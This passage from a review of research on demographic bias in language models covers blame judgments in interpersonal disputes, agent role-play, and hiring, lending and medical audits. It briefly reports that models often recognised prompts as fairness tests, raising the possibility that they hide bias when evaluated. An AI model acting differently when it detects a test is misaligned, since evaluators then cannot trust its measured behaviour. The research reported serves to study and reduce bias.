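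Earlier studies offer ways to keep the content fixed. *Consistent but Biased* (2026) simulated a spine surgery department whose chair made the final decision. The researchers generated the evidence for each case once, replayed it to chairs with different personalities, and included a chair with no persona as a control. A study could come close to the crossed design by replacing the personalities with demographic labels and adding a version in which the chair is just another colleague.

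Weeber and colleagues' method could handle more attributes, including rank. They vary features such as gender, nationality and occupation at the same time and use regression to estimate the effect of each with the others held constant. If rank were added, the regression would also need a term for each combination of rank and identity, because using only separate terms for the two would again mean assuming that they don't interact.

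No published study appears to have varied rank and demographic identity independently in conversations between agents. Tan and Lee varied both, but they used different scenes for equal and unequal power, and each scene had only one reply.

### Accurate simulation or fair treatment

If someone ran this experiment and found that supervisors turned down immigrant employees more often, researchers would still disagree about whether the model had done something wrong. Those who study fairness would call the result discrimination, but those who use agents to simulate society might consider it a realistic picture of a workplace.

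*Position* (Anthis, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a defence of social simulation, defines bias in a simulation as systematic inaccuracy about a group. By that definition, a simulation isn't biased when it accurately reproduces a real prejudice. If English people hold a mistaken view of the French, a simulation of English people should include that mistake. About 90% of the executives of the largest American companies are men, so a simulation with equal numbers of men and women would misrepresent them. Anthis and colleagues add that training a model to be harmless can make it a worse simulator, because the training can censor biases people really have.

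*To Mask or to Mirror* (Qian, Tsai and colleagues, 2025) shows how an inaccurate simulation can mislead researchers. In the experiment, 748 people in groups of four discussed how to survive at sea and chose a leader. Groups that could see each other's names and pronouns elected men 65% of the time, compared with 55% for groups that used neutral aliases such as "Bear". The researchers then gave agents the participants' profiles and the transcripts of their discussions. When aliases replaced names and pronouns, the share of men elected rose from 50% to 59% for GPT-4.1 mini and from 57% to 73% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Anyone who planned the experiment using these two models would have expected aliases to help men. The drop among human groups is uncertain because there were fewer than 200 of them, but the example shows why a simulation used to test a remedy for prejudice needs to reproduce that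 prejudice.

Advocates of fairness have a strong counterargument because agents also do real work. In Li and colleagues' science task, there was no human prejudice to study and each question had a correct answer, yet the labels affected whether the group found it. An agent that screens applicants or helps settle a dispute also affects people, and they gain nothing if it realistically imitates a biased manager.

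Fairness researchers can also question the simulations' accuracy. Weeber and colleagues found that models sometimes reverse human prejudices. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026), simulated changes of opinion matched people's only when the agents started from realistic opinions, and the match got worse as those opinions became less realistic. *Simulating Society Requires Simulating Thought* (2025) warns that agents can flatten a group into one typical member, which could mislead a government that used a simulated town meeting to plan flood insurance. Anthis and colleagues acknowledge that simulations predict particular groups' behaviour much less well than whole populations'.

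Fairer results can also mislead if the choice was easier. Qian and colleagues report that Claude's groups nearly always chose one of their most capable members, falling short of the best possible leader by an average of 2%, compared with 14.5% for the human groups. They suggest that Claude corrects for bias when it can see who people are. But ties for first place were evidently very common in Claude's groups, which made it much easier to choose a good leader. The top scorers included both a man and someone who wasn't a man in 93% of Claude's groups, compared with 36% of the human groups.

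*Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2025) takes a middle position, arguing that developers should remove biases that don't match real behaviour, since those are both harmful and inaccurate, and decide about the rest based on the simulation's purpose. That seems right, but anyone who defends a prejudiced agent as realistic then needs to compare it with people in the same situation, as Qian and colleagues did. Li and colleagues had no such comparison, so we can't yet treat the low trust in White agents as realistic.

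Simulating prejudice accurately is useful for planning a study or trying out a policy such as anonymous applications, as long as researchers check the results against people. An agent that advises or assesses someone, or makes decisions about them, should treat people fairly. Some products need both. For example, a program that trains managers might include a prejudiced supervisor for them to confront, but it should grade all the managers by the same standard.

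## Verdicts on conflicts between two people

People sometimes describe a quarrel to a language model and ask who was in the wrong. The model then assesses how one person, the *judged party*, behaved towards another, the *affected party*. A test that changes only the judged party's gender can't detect whether the model also treats the same behaviour differently depending on the affected party's gender. To measure both effects, researchers need four versions of each dispute, one for each combination of a man or a woman in the two roles.

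In *Language Models Show a 'Women-Are-Wonderful' Effect in Blame Attribution*, Sharma, Gaikwad and colleagues (2026) created these four versions of 11,270 posts from AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on whether the poster was at fault. The poster is the judged party, and the other person is the affected party. The researchers kept only posts with one other party, a stated gender for both people and at least 70% agreement among the voters. GPT-4o then rewrote each post, changing only gendered words such as pronouns and kinship terms.

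Four models judged every version: GPT-5 mini, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen-32B, and "DeepSeek" (a version of Qwen-32B trained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1). They had to either blame or excuse the poster, and a verdict that everyone was at fault counted as blame.

In one post, the poster refuses to move near a partner's university because the degree seems unlikely to justify the extra rent and student debt. All four models excuse a man who refuses to move for his boyfriend, but when the partner is a girlfriend, three blame him and only DeepSeek still excuses him. In the boyfriend version, GPT-5 mini calls it reasonable to expect a partner to consider the cost of another degree. In the girlfriend version, it objects that he is pressuring her about her career decisions, although it also blames her for enrolling and then quitting.

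### How often the verdicts changed

Sharma and colleagues compared pairs of versions that differed in one person's gender. The verdict flipped in 5.2% of comparisons for Llama, 6.3% for DeepSeek, 10.7% for GPT-5 mini and 19.1% for Qwen. For each model, 64% to 73% of the flips favoured women, either by excusing a female poster or by blaming someone whose behaviour affected a woman.

The flip rates include random variation, since a model can give different verdicts on the same post. The researchers ran 150 posts five times each, and GPT-5 mini's verdicts matched its majority verdict for the post 90% to 93% of the time. This implies that two runs of an identical post would disagree in roughly 11% to 20% of cases, at least as often as the gender swaps changed the verdict. Rerunning would also change DeepSeek's verdicts at least as often as the swaps did. For Llama and Qwen, the swaps changed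 more verdicts than rerunning would.

Random flips would mostly cancel out, so they can't explain why most flips favoured women. The table shows how often each model blamed the poster in each version, along with the odds ratios from a regression that estimates the effects of both people's genders together.

| Model | Man affects man | Man affects woman | Woman affects man | Woman affects woman | Odds ratio, female poster | Odds ratio, female other party |
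|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 14% | 23% | 13% | 21% | 0.65 | 9.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7% | 11% | 6% | 10% | 0.48 | 8.1 |
| DeepSeek | 3% | 6% | 2% | 5% | 0.74 | 3.5 |
| Qwen-32B | 20% | 30% | 20% | 29% | 0.91 | 2.7 |

Making the poster a woman lowered the odds of blame (the probability of blame divided by the probability of no blame) by 9% to 52%, depending on the model. Making the other party a woman multiplied the odds by 2.7 to 9.2.

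With a male poster, GPT-5 mini's blame rate rose from 14% to 23%, far less than a ninefold increase, even though the odds ratio was 9.2. The ratio describes the change for a single post, and most posts are so clear-cut that the change makes little difference. Multiplying the odds by 9.2 raises a 0.1% chance of a blame verdict to only 0.9%, but it raises a 25% chance to 75%.

The highest ratios may also be overestimates. Under the regression's assumptions, the odds ratio should be close to the number of flips towards blame divided by the number of flips away from it. For GPT-5 mini, changing the other party from a man to a woman produced 2,263 flips towards blame and 447 away from it, a ratio of 5.1. The same calculation gives 4.4 for Llama, 2.4 for DeepSeek and 2.7 for Qwen. The regression also assumes a particular distribution of differences between posts, and this assumption may have inflated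 its estimates for GPT-5 mini, Llama and DeepSeek.

The other party's gender affects the verdict more than the poster's does. The net effect, counted as verdict flips that favoured women minus those that favoured men, is 0.9 to 1.6 percentage points for the poster's gender and 2.6 to 9.4 points for the other party's. A study that changed only the poster's gender would therefore have missed most of the bias. A study that swapped both at once, turning a man's complaint about his girlfriend into a woman's complaint about her boyfriend, would show a large difference but not whose gender caused it.

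When two verdicts conflict, either could be the wrong one. Reddit's voters had blamed the poster in 44% of the posts that Llama judged more harshly when the other party was a woman, compared with 17% of the posts where its verdict never changed. In some of the posts where it did change, Llama may have been wrong to excuse bad behaviour towards a man.

### The person affected or the person described

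In AmItheAsshole posts, the narrator is always the person being judged, so the role of the affected party can't be separated from the role of the person the narrator describes. In *Gender Disparities in LLM-Based Intimate Partner Violence Detection*, Prama, Fudolig and colleagues (2026) instead used 475 posts from a relationship advice forum in which the narrator is the victim and the partner is the accused. They made versions with the same four gender combinations and asked four models whether each post described abuse.

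When the victim was a man, changing the accused partner from a man to a woman lowered the odds of a finding of abuse by 17% to 50%, depending on the model. The victim's gender had a less consistent effect. When the accused was a man, making the victim a woman didn't significantly raise the odds in any model and lowered them in two. The details need some caution because Gemini 3's results for two women and for two men are identical on all ten questions, which suggests a copying error.

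The judged party's gender therefore had the more consistent effect here, the reverse of what Sharma and colleagues found. But in both studies, the gender of the person the narrator described mattered more, possibly because the text signals it more strongly. In one of Sharma and colleagues' posts, the narrator's gender appears only in the letter after the age, "28m" or "28f", while the partner's appears in "boyfriend" or "girlfriend" and in every "he" or "she" that follows. A manual check of 50 rewritten posts found that the other party's intended gender was clear in all of them and the poster's in 92%.

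Neither study tests this explanation, but a researcher could by retelling each post in the third person, with names and pronouns for both people. If the affected party's gender still had the larger effect, the original interpretation would be much better supported.

### Advice to people who describe their own misconduct

Si, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harsher on Male?*, studied full replies instead of one-word verdicts. They gave ten models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 1,298 scenarios in which the narrator describes their own bad behaviour and asks for the model's opinion. In one, the narrator keeps bees with a partner, has spent the money for the bees' winter sugar on something else, and tells the partner to trust their vision. Gemini 3 Pro scored the replies on six measures. The table shows the average difference in scores between replies to male and female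 narrators across the ten models.

| Male narrator minus female narrator | Close relationships | Public conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Punitive words | +3.3 | +1.2 |
| Severity rating (1 to 5) | +0.40 | +0.04 |
| Share of reply spent correcting or lecturing | +14 points | +9 points |
| Full blame for the narrator | +23 points | +6 points |
| Empathetic or explanatory words | −1.3 | −0.9 |
| Share of reply showing empathy for the narrator | −9 points | −4 points |

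All ten models assigned full blame to male narrators more often than to female narrators in both kinds of conflict. In close relationships, the gap ranged from 7.5 points for Kimi-2.5 to 37.4 points for Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro. The scores don't seem to depend much on the evaluator, since GPT-5.4's scores showed a gap in the same direction in 97.5% of cases. Three volunteers who compared 200 pairs of replies without knowing the narrator's gender mostly agreed with the scores.

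Part of the difference between the two columns may come from how the scenarios change gender. In the relationship scenarios, a man with a girlfriend becomes a woman with a boyfriend, so both people's genders change. In the public conflicts, such as a colleague taking credit for someone's work, only the narrator's gender changes. The 23-point gap therefore reflects the genders of both the person judged and the person affected, while the 6-point gap reflects only the gender of the person judged. Similarly, swapping both genders in the Reddit posts changed GPT-5 mini's blame rate by 10 points, while changing only the poster's gender changed it by one or two. The public conflicts also involve different behaviour, which may account for some of the difference.

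### Violence against a man or a woman

In *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous*, Bolzoni and Capraro (2026) changed only the victim's gender. They asked ten models from nine companies whether it would be acceptable to abuse or torture a woman, or a man, to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. Each model answered each version 50 times on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The table gives the average ratings for the seven models whose answers depended on the victim's gender.

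| Model | Abuse a woman | Abuse a man | Torture a woman | Torture a man |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 | 1.00 | 7.00 | 5.08 | 6.88 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.48 | 7.00 | 7.00 | 7.00 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.04 | 6.10 | 1.22 | 5.44 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.87 | 7.00 | 6.74 | 7.00 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 5.32 | 7.00 | 6.94 | 6.98 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 4.12 | 4.78 | 4.84 | 6.20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 4.79 | 5.06 | 5.00 | 5.10 |

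Wherever the ratings differed significantly by gender, the model rated violence against a man as more acceptable. The other three models showed no gap because each gave the same answer every time. Llama 4 Scout and Microsoft Copilot always chose 1, and DeepSeek V4-Flash always chose 7. Such extreme answers could hide a bias that would appear in a less clear-cut case. Claude Fable 5 refused to answer 16 of the 50 questions about abusing a woman but none of those about abusing a man.

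Fifty answers to the same question show how consistently a model responds to that wording, but not whether it would respond the same way to another dilemma. The size of any one model's gap is therefore less informative than the fact that the models' gaps run in the same direction.

The models did differ in direction on a separate task. Bolzoni and Capraro showed them phrases written in the style of a child, such as one about a favourite doll or action figure, and asked them to imagine the writer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Mistral Small 4 attributed stereotypically masculine phrases to girls more often than they attributed feminine phrases to boys. Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4-Flash and Qwen3.6 did the reverse. The other five models showed no significant difference. Claude's result was no longer significant without the control phrases, which stated the writer's gender.

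This task measures which stereotypes a model will break rather than whom it blames or protects, so models can disagree here and still show a consistent pattern in their moral judgments. Earlier models showed that pattern too. *Evaluating Gender Bias of LLMs in Making Morality Judgements* (Bajaj, Lei and colleagues, 2024) tested ten models on 908 pairs of stories that differed in the main character's gender. A model's verdicts differed on up to 24% of pairs, and when they did, the woman got the better verdict in 63% to 88% of cases. The 24% figure is probably higher than it would be for ordinary stories, because the researchers selected stories on which GPT-3.5's verdicts seemed to depend on gender.

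### Why models might favour women

One explanation is that models treat harm to a woman as worse than the same harm to a man. This would fit the results for the violence dilemma and for the affected party in the Reddit posts. Bolzoni and Capraro cite experiments in which people were more willing to sacrifice a man than a woman, so models could have learned this bias from human writing. But the explanation doesn't fit the abuse study well, since a model with this bias should find abuse more readily when a man's victim is a woman, and none of the four models did.

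A model may instead assume that a woman is more vulnerable and therefore suffered more. This stereotype differs from protectiveness, which concerns how much her suffering matters. To look for such assumptions, Sharma and colleagues had their models rate the other party in some of the posts on seven ten-point scales. The models rated women 0.30 to 0.61 points higher than men on vulnerability and 0.15 to 0.22 points lower on control over the situation.

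The models also rated the same actions as more reasonable when a woman took them. Increases in sympathy, perceived harm and reasonableness more consistently predicted a change towards blaming the poster than increases in vulnerability did. This suggests a general tendency to view women positively, which psychologists call the women-are-wonderful effect, and not only a stereotype of women as vulnerable. However, the ratings may result from a model already favoring one person rather than explain its verdict. Posts that stated exactly how much harm each person suffered would help separate protectiveness from the vulnerability stereotype.

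In the violence dilemma, the average gap across all ten models was 2.13 points for abuse and 0.78 for torture. If the gap came only from an assumption that women are more fragile, it should be large for both. The larger gap for abuse suggests that many models associate the word with public discussion about violence against women. GPT-5.5 is an exception, with gaps of more than four points for both.

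Stereotypes about men as perpetrators could also contribute. They would explain why models found abuse more often when a man's partner was a man than when his partner was a woman, and why male narrators got harsher replies in the public conflicts, where the prompts didn't state the other person's gender.

Safety training might create or strengthen the bias if it teaches models to avoid seeming hostile to women. Si and colleagues found that instruction-tuned versions of Qwen often used even more punitive language towards men than the base model did. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) gives indirect support. When a prompt named an occupation but no gender, the odds of the model making the character a woman were 2.3 times as high after the first stage of further training as in the base model, and 3.1 times as high after the last. But further training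 teaches many things besides safety, so neither result shows that safety training is the cause.

Other evidence suggests that training is not the main cause of this gender bias. Levy, Adler and colleagues (2024), in *Gender Bias in Decision-Making with Large Language Models*, asked 13 models which spouse was right in a series of marital disputes, and all of them favoured women. Judging by the paper's scores, in disputes between a man and a woman, OpenAI's text-davinci-002 chose the woman about 82% of the time, compared with 66% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which had explicit safety training. The two models also differ in other ways. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) examined five reward models, which score answers during training, and found no shared direction of gender bias. If training were the main cause, we might expect the reward models to agree more.

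These explanations are compatible, and different models may favour women for different reasons. Testing the same model before and after each stage of training, while varying each person's gender separately, would show when each effect appears.

### Whether power changes the effect

Sharma and colleagues didn't vary power, and readers can't infer its effect from their breakdown by relationship. They sorted the other parties into romantic partners, family, friends and everyone else. The family group combines parents with children, and the last group combines bosses, employees and neighbours.

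They also labelled the posts by theme and found that the other party's gender had a smaller effect in family conflicts and a larger one in conflicts about relationships and communication. In the 1,027 posts about work, the effect didn't differ significantly from that in other posts. But the other party in a post about work might be a boss, a colleague or a spouse who works too late. In the Manhattan Institute's *Fairness in AI Decisions About People* (2026), models choosing which of two people to blame for a failed project chose men and women about equally often, so the pattern in personal conflicts may not carry over to the workplace.

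Levy and colleagues came closer to measuring whether unequal power changes the effect of gender. Of their 29 disputes, 16 were "traditional", with one spouse acting as head of the household, and 13 were between equals. For most models, the preference for women was smaller in the traditional disputes. If unequal power widened group gaps, we would expect the opposite.

This may be because some of the traditional disputes are easy to judge. In one, a spouse comes home drunk and wants sex, and the other doesn't. A sensible judge would side with the spouse who doesn't, whatever their names, so a preference between men and women is unlikely to affect the verdict. The topics were also unbalanced, since all four disputes about childcare were traditional and all five about money were between equals.

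A researcher could run a better test on the Reddit data by separating parents from children and, if there are enough posts, bosses from employees, since the labels for the other party originally included specific words such as "mum". A cleaner test would vary rank and gender independently, as in the design for conversations between agents. For example, the poster could refuse to cover a Saturday shift for a colleague, a boss or a junior employee, in each of the four gender combinations.

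## Decisions about applicants, patients and claimants

Language models also screen job applicants, assess loan requests and recommend tests for patients. In these cases the model acts for an institution, and the person affected can't easily refuse the result. Most studies of such decisions use the counterfactual test, changing only the person's identity and comparing how often the model gives a favorable answer. Nearly every case involves unequal power and usually has no equal-power version for comparison, so these studies measure the difference between groups but not whether unequal power changes it.

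In June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday must face claims that its algorithms discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers. Nearly all of the largest American companies use Workday's screening software. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) describes the case as the first to target automated hiring decisions so broadly.

### Seventy decisions by Claude 2

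*Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (Tamkin, Askell and colleagues, 2023) was an early test that used 70 decision questions, including whether to grant parole, approve an organ transplant, offer a job or accept a returned purchase. A language model wrote the questions, and the researchers kept these 70 after checking them by hand. Each prompt describes a person in a paragraph, and a "yes" is always good for that person. The researchers filled in every combination of nine ages, three genders and five races, which made 9,450 prompts. In a second set, they replaced the race and gender labels with names.

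They recorded the probability *p* that Anthropic's model Claude 2.0 would answer yes, and used regression to estimate a *discrimination score* for each group. The score is the average difference in log-odds between that group and a baseline, a 60-year-old white man:

D = ln(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) − ln(p₀ / (1 − p₀))

Here p₁ is the probability of a yes for the group and p₀ the probability for the baseline. If the baseline applicant has a 50% chance of a yes, a score of 1 gives the other applicant a 73% chance. As with the odds ratios for blame, a large score needn't mean many changed decisions, because the probability changes little when the baseline is already near 0% or 100%.

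Claude 2 favoured women, non-binary people and all the non-white groups over the baseline, and disfavoured people over 60. The racial gaps were much smaller when names signalled race, and the gap for Black people was no longer statistically significant. Emotional wording, such as saying the choice was incredibly important, tended to widen the gaps, while a formal list of facts narrowed them.

Power varied widely among the 70 decisions, although the researchers didn't design them to test it. The questions included parole and whether to go on a date, and a parole board controls much more of someone's life than a potential date does. The direction of the gaps was broadly the same across decisions, and Black people almost always did better than white people. This is weak evidence that Claude 2's racial preference didn't depend on power. Anthropic has published the prompts, so a researcher could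 test this with power ratings, as for the role-play scenes.

Tamkin and colleagues then tried adding instructions to the prompts. In two of the most effective, they told the model either that discrimination was illegal, or that the demographic details were included only because of a technical quirk and it should decide as if they were absent. With either instruction, the average score fell to about 0.15, which would turn a 50% chance of a yes into 54%. At the time, this suggested that a sentence or two could remove most of the problem.

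### Hiring for a real company

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave models real résumés from IT workers, varied the names to signal race and gender, and included one of four instructions against bias. With a simple prompt, the race and gender gaps in the models' answers were close to zero, as earlier researchers had found. The instructions were much less reliable when the prompt was more realistic.

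They then kept the instructions against bias in the prompt and added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's description, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended interviews for Black applicants 6 to 9 percentage points more often than for White applicants with the same résumé. The gap for the open-weight model Mistral Small rose from 2 points to 11. Women also did better than men, though usually by a smaller margin.

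The effect of each addition depended on the rest of the prompt. When the three commercial models had to explain their reasoning before answering, Meta's description no longer produced a measurable gap. The gap returned when the researchers also told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet for this last test because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly everyone.

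Meta's company description praises diversity, which might have encouraged the models to favour Black applicants and women. Karvonen and Marks removed every such phrase, and the gaps stayed about the same size. Alternatively, context may leave more applicants close to the cut-off, where a slight preference can decide the outcome. This would explain the effect of the top-10% instruction better than that of the company description, which doesn't set a standard.

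The top-10% instruction is also the closest these experiments come to varying power, since an employer who can reject nine in ten applicants depends less on any one of them. But the instruction changes the hiring standard too, and the employer makes the decision with or without it, so it can't replace a comparison between parties with equal power.

### Hiring audits of later models

Gao and colleagues compared the gaps across 14 models by giving each the same entry-level job postings and pairs of invented profiles that differed only in name. Each model decided whether to offer a phone interview, with about 24,000 pairs per model for race and 48,000 for gender. The table shows the differences in interview rates for five of the models, in percentage points.

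| Model | White minus Black | Men minus women |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.37 | −0.03 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | −0.14 | +0.11 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo, released in 2023, was the only model that significantly favoured White names or men. Its racial gap was larger than the 1.6 points found in a field experiment with large American employers. The later models either showed no significant gap or favoured Black names and women. The largest of these gaps were 3.01 points in favour of Black names (Llama 3.1 8B) and 5.80 points in favour of women (Claude 3 Haiku).

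Gao and colleagues suggest that newer training methods reversed the bias and then moved models towards neutrality. That is plausible, but only one of their models dates from 2023. Claude 2, also released that year, already favoured women and non-white people in Anthropic's test. The developer's training choices may therefore matter more than the year a model was released.

These small gaps come from a larger number of changed decisions. GPT-3.5 Turbo treated the two applicants differently in 1,396 pairs, or 5.8% of the total, preferring the White name in 953 and the Black name in 443. The audit didn't include a neutral edit, such as swapping one White name for another, so we can't tell how many of these changes were due to race, but random changes would have split about evenly between the two names.

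Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, searched for influences missing from models' stated reasoning. They had a language model suggest details that might affect a decision, then added and removed each detail and compared the answers. They tested seven models from 2025 on the résumés that Karvonen and Marks had used, and all the unstated effects of race and gender they found favoured Black applicants or women, by 2.7 to 5.1 percentage points. One model also favoured Spanish speakers, which could be legitimate for some jobs. About a third of the effects detected across hiring, loans and university admissions have confidence intervals that include zero, so the shared direction is more convincing than any single figure.

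### Rating applicants and ranking them

Audits may disagree partly because they use different question formats. *FairFund-Bench* (2026) tests models on 3,000 invented appeals for charitable aid, in which every group appears equally often with every cause of need. Models rated Black claimants slightly higher than White ones when scoring appeals one at a time, but placed Asian claimants slightly lower when ranking appeals side by side.

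Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, checked whether this reversal also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They tested five current models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model rated applications from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions and ranked groups of four. Only the names signalled race and gender. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction for the number of tests. In hiring, shortlisting rates for Black and White applicants differed by 0.2 percentage points, and ratings favoured Black applicants by 0.047 points.

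A model might hide a preference if it recognises the test. When four copies of one application differed only in the names, the models always ranked them equal, and they usually described the prompt as a fairness test when asked what it was for. But they also ranked copies equal when the only difference was a detail such as a hobby, so the ties are not evidence of how the models treat race. To make the comparison less obvious, Vohra and Ravikiran mixed applications of different quality. The models then called the prompt a fairness test without being asked only 2% of the time, and there was still no detectable racial gap.

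This result is strongest for hiring, where extra data let the researchers rule out a ranking penalty as large as the one in *FairFund-Bench* (0.067 places, or about one place in every 15 rankings). They could not rule out a penalty of that size in lending or triage. When they reran the original charity appeals on the five models, both results were in the same direction as before, but neither was statistically significant.

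The order of the list mattered at least as much as the names. Applicants listed first gained 0.11 places on average, but this was not significantly larger than the largest demographic effect. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) also found an order effect in *Can AI Judge You?*, where four models compared résumés in pairs. Across 210 résumés for 14 jobs, they found little or no bias when names signalled race, ethnicity or, for Indian applicants, a constitutionally protected caste.

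These null results are compatible with Karvonen and Marks's findings because Vohra and Ravikiran used short prompts without the company descriptions that brought out gaps in earlier models. Newer models may have improved, or the gaps may return once the prompt describes a real employer. Testing the newest models with and without company descriptions would show which explanation is right.

### Loans and immigration

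In lending, a model can discriminate by giving different weight to the same financial facts. Arcuschin and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4's loan approval rate was 3.7 percentage points higher when an added sentence identified the applicant as a member of a minority religion. In one pair of applications with the same debt-to-income ratio, the model treated the ratio as a decisive problem in one and as outweighed by good credit in the other. Its reasoning cited religion in only 12.4% of the decisions that changed.

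In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) examined what happens inside a model when its decisions look fair. They gave 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications to Google's Gemma 3 12B. The applications in each pair differed only in whether the name was associated with Black or White Americans. The model showed no racial gap in approvals or in how strongly it preferred one answer. But its *activations*, the internal numbers it computes as it processes a prompt, differed between the two groups, and the difference grew through most of the network.

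To see whether this difference could affect decisions, they added an enlarged version of it to the activations. In some layers, this reversed nearly all the tested decisions in one direction, such as from approval to denial, while pushing the activations the other way had much less effect. The favoured direction was opposite in Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen2.5. The experiment shows that the model still holds information about race that can influence a decision. It doesn't show that an ordinary name would change the outcome, because the added signal was at least five times the average difference between the groups.

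In a related test, Tripathy and Buckmann had another model rewrite the prompt repeatedly. This produced wording that contained no direct request for biased decisions but made Gemma significantly biased against applicants with Black-associated names. The result is more worrying for a bank, because a model that passes an audit with one prompt could fail with another.

There is less evidence about claims for protection or residence. No audit of asylum decisions by current models appears to exist. In the closest study, *Digital Gatekeepers* (2025), models made immigration decisions. Most nationalities had no significant effect, but the models still showed some preference for more privileged groups. These results may not apply to asylum decisions, which depend on whether the person is in danger, whereas immigration officers can weigh skills and education.

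### Recommendations for patients

The largest medical study, led by the physician Mahmud Omar and published in April 2025, used 1,000 emergency cases. According to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?*, the researchers gave each case 32 patient backgrounds while keeping the clinical details the same, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations from nine models. The recommendations covered how urgently to treat the patient, which tests and treatments to use, and whether to order a mental health evaluation.

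UCSF CODEX's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias* reports that models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health evaluations for patients labelled as Black, unhoused or LGBTQIA+, even when these weren't clinically necessary. The models recommended advanced scans more often for high-income patients and no further tests more often for low-income patients.

It is harder to tell who benefits from these gaps than in Anthropic's test, where a yes was always good for the applicant. Faster treatment can save a life, but an unnecessary procedure puts the patient at risk. An unneeded psychiatric evaluation can also give the hospital more control over someone who came in with a physical complaint. Counting every extra recommendation as an advantage would make some of these patients look favoured when the model was applying a stereotype.

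Yang and colleagues found that a paraphrase can change about as many medical answers as a change of gender, so identity may not explain every changed recommendation. But random changes alone would not explain why the same groups were repeatedly sent for the same kinds of care.

Other medical results disadvantage women. In *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* (2025), a study of three Chinese models, Qwen suggested that women needed less pain medication than men. It also more often recommended transferring patients who were uninsured.

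### Male and female managers

Models that help employers choose managers also affect who gets power over other people. In *BiasLab*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked ten models whether male managers tend to be more effective than female managers, and separately whether female managers tend to be more effective. They asked both questions in 12 languages and scored the answers from −2 (strong disagreement) to +2 (strong agreement).

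They conclude that all ten models favour female managers, partly because they read the scores as showing that most models endorse the claim that women are better. But before averaging, they reversed the sign of the answers to that claim, so that a positive number meant disagreement, and the published scores seem to be the reversed ones. GPT-5.2's published scores for the two claims are −2.00 and 0.98, which average to its overall score of −0.51 only if the second number is already reversed. The table undoes this reversal for five of the models.

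| Model | "Male managers are more effective" | "Female managers are more effective" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | −2.00 | −0.98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −1.82 | −0.89 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −1.72 | −0.94 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −1.17 | −0.80 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −1.15 | +0.09 |

Nine of the ten models rejected both claims on average, but they rejected the one favouring men more strongly. The exception, Llama 4 Maverick, was almost neutral about the claim favouring women. The difference is mostly in how firmly the models reject a generalisation, and it doesn't show whether they would promote a woman over an equally qualified man.

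The test also has no equal-power comparison. Researchers could easily add one by replacing "managers" with "colleagues" in both claims and checking whether the difference between the scores shrinks. If it did, the models' answers about gender would depend partly on who holds authority.

A model's general opinions may be a poor guide to its decisions. In the same study, most models disagreed more with the claim that organisations gain more from hiring younger workers than with the claim that they gain more from hiring older ones. Claude 2's decisions, however, disfavoured older people. These were different models, so the results don't directly contradict each other, but they are a reason to test the decisions themselves.

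### Why the direction varies

Most of the gaps that favour women and Black applicants appear when a model decides whether to grant something, such as an interview or a loan. Training against discrimination may have made models less likely to refuse these groups. Tamkin and colleagues suggest that Claude 2 may have generalised too far from training examples meant to counter racism and sexism, or that the people who rated its answers had different preferences from the average American voter. They didn't test either explanation. Models also tend to favour women in personal disputes, where no institution is involved.

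Gaps in the other direction seem more common when a model estimates something about a person. A prompt about how much pain relief a woman needs, or what salary an applicant should get, may not look like a test of fairness, so stereotypes may affect the answer more. Vohra and Ravikiran cite an experiment by Nghiem and colleagues in which models favoured some groups when choosing whom to hire but penalised them when setting salaries. That result fits this explanation, although the tasks also differed in whether the model compared candidates or assessed them one at a time.

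The wording of a job advertisement may also affect the direction of the bias. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) describes research in which advertisements in male-dominated fields emphasised leadership and technical skill, and ChatGPT's assessments of candidates reproduced this gendered framing. An audit that uses the same neutral advertisement for every job would miss this effect.

The way a prompt signals a person's demographics affects the size of the gap between groups and sometimes its direction, so different cues can lead to opposite conclusions about the same model. Claude 2's racial preferences, for example, shrank when names replaced explicit labels. The choice of cue may partly explain why the medical study, which used labels, found large differences by race, while Vohra and Ravikiran, who used names, found none in triage. The two studies also used different models and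 cases.

Separate averages for race and gender can hide a gap against people with a particular combination of race and gender. Roy and colleagues cite a large experiment by An and colleagues in which models gave higher scores to applicants with female names but lower scores to applicants with Black male names and comparable qualifications. A model could favour Black applicants on average and still score a Black man below a White man, if Black women gain enough to raise the average.

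### Removing identity from the application

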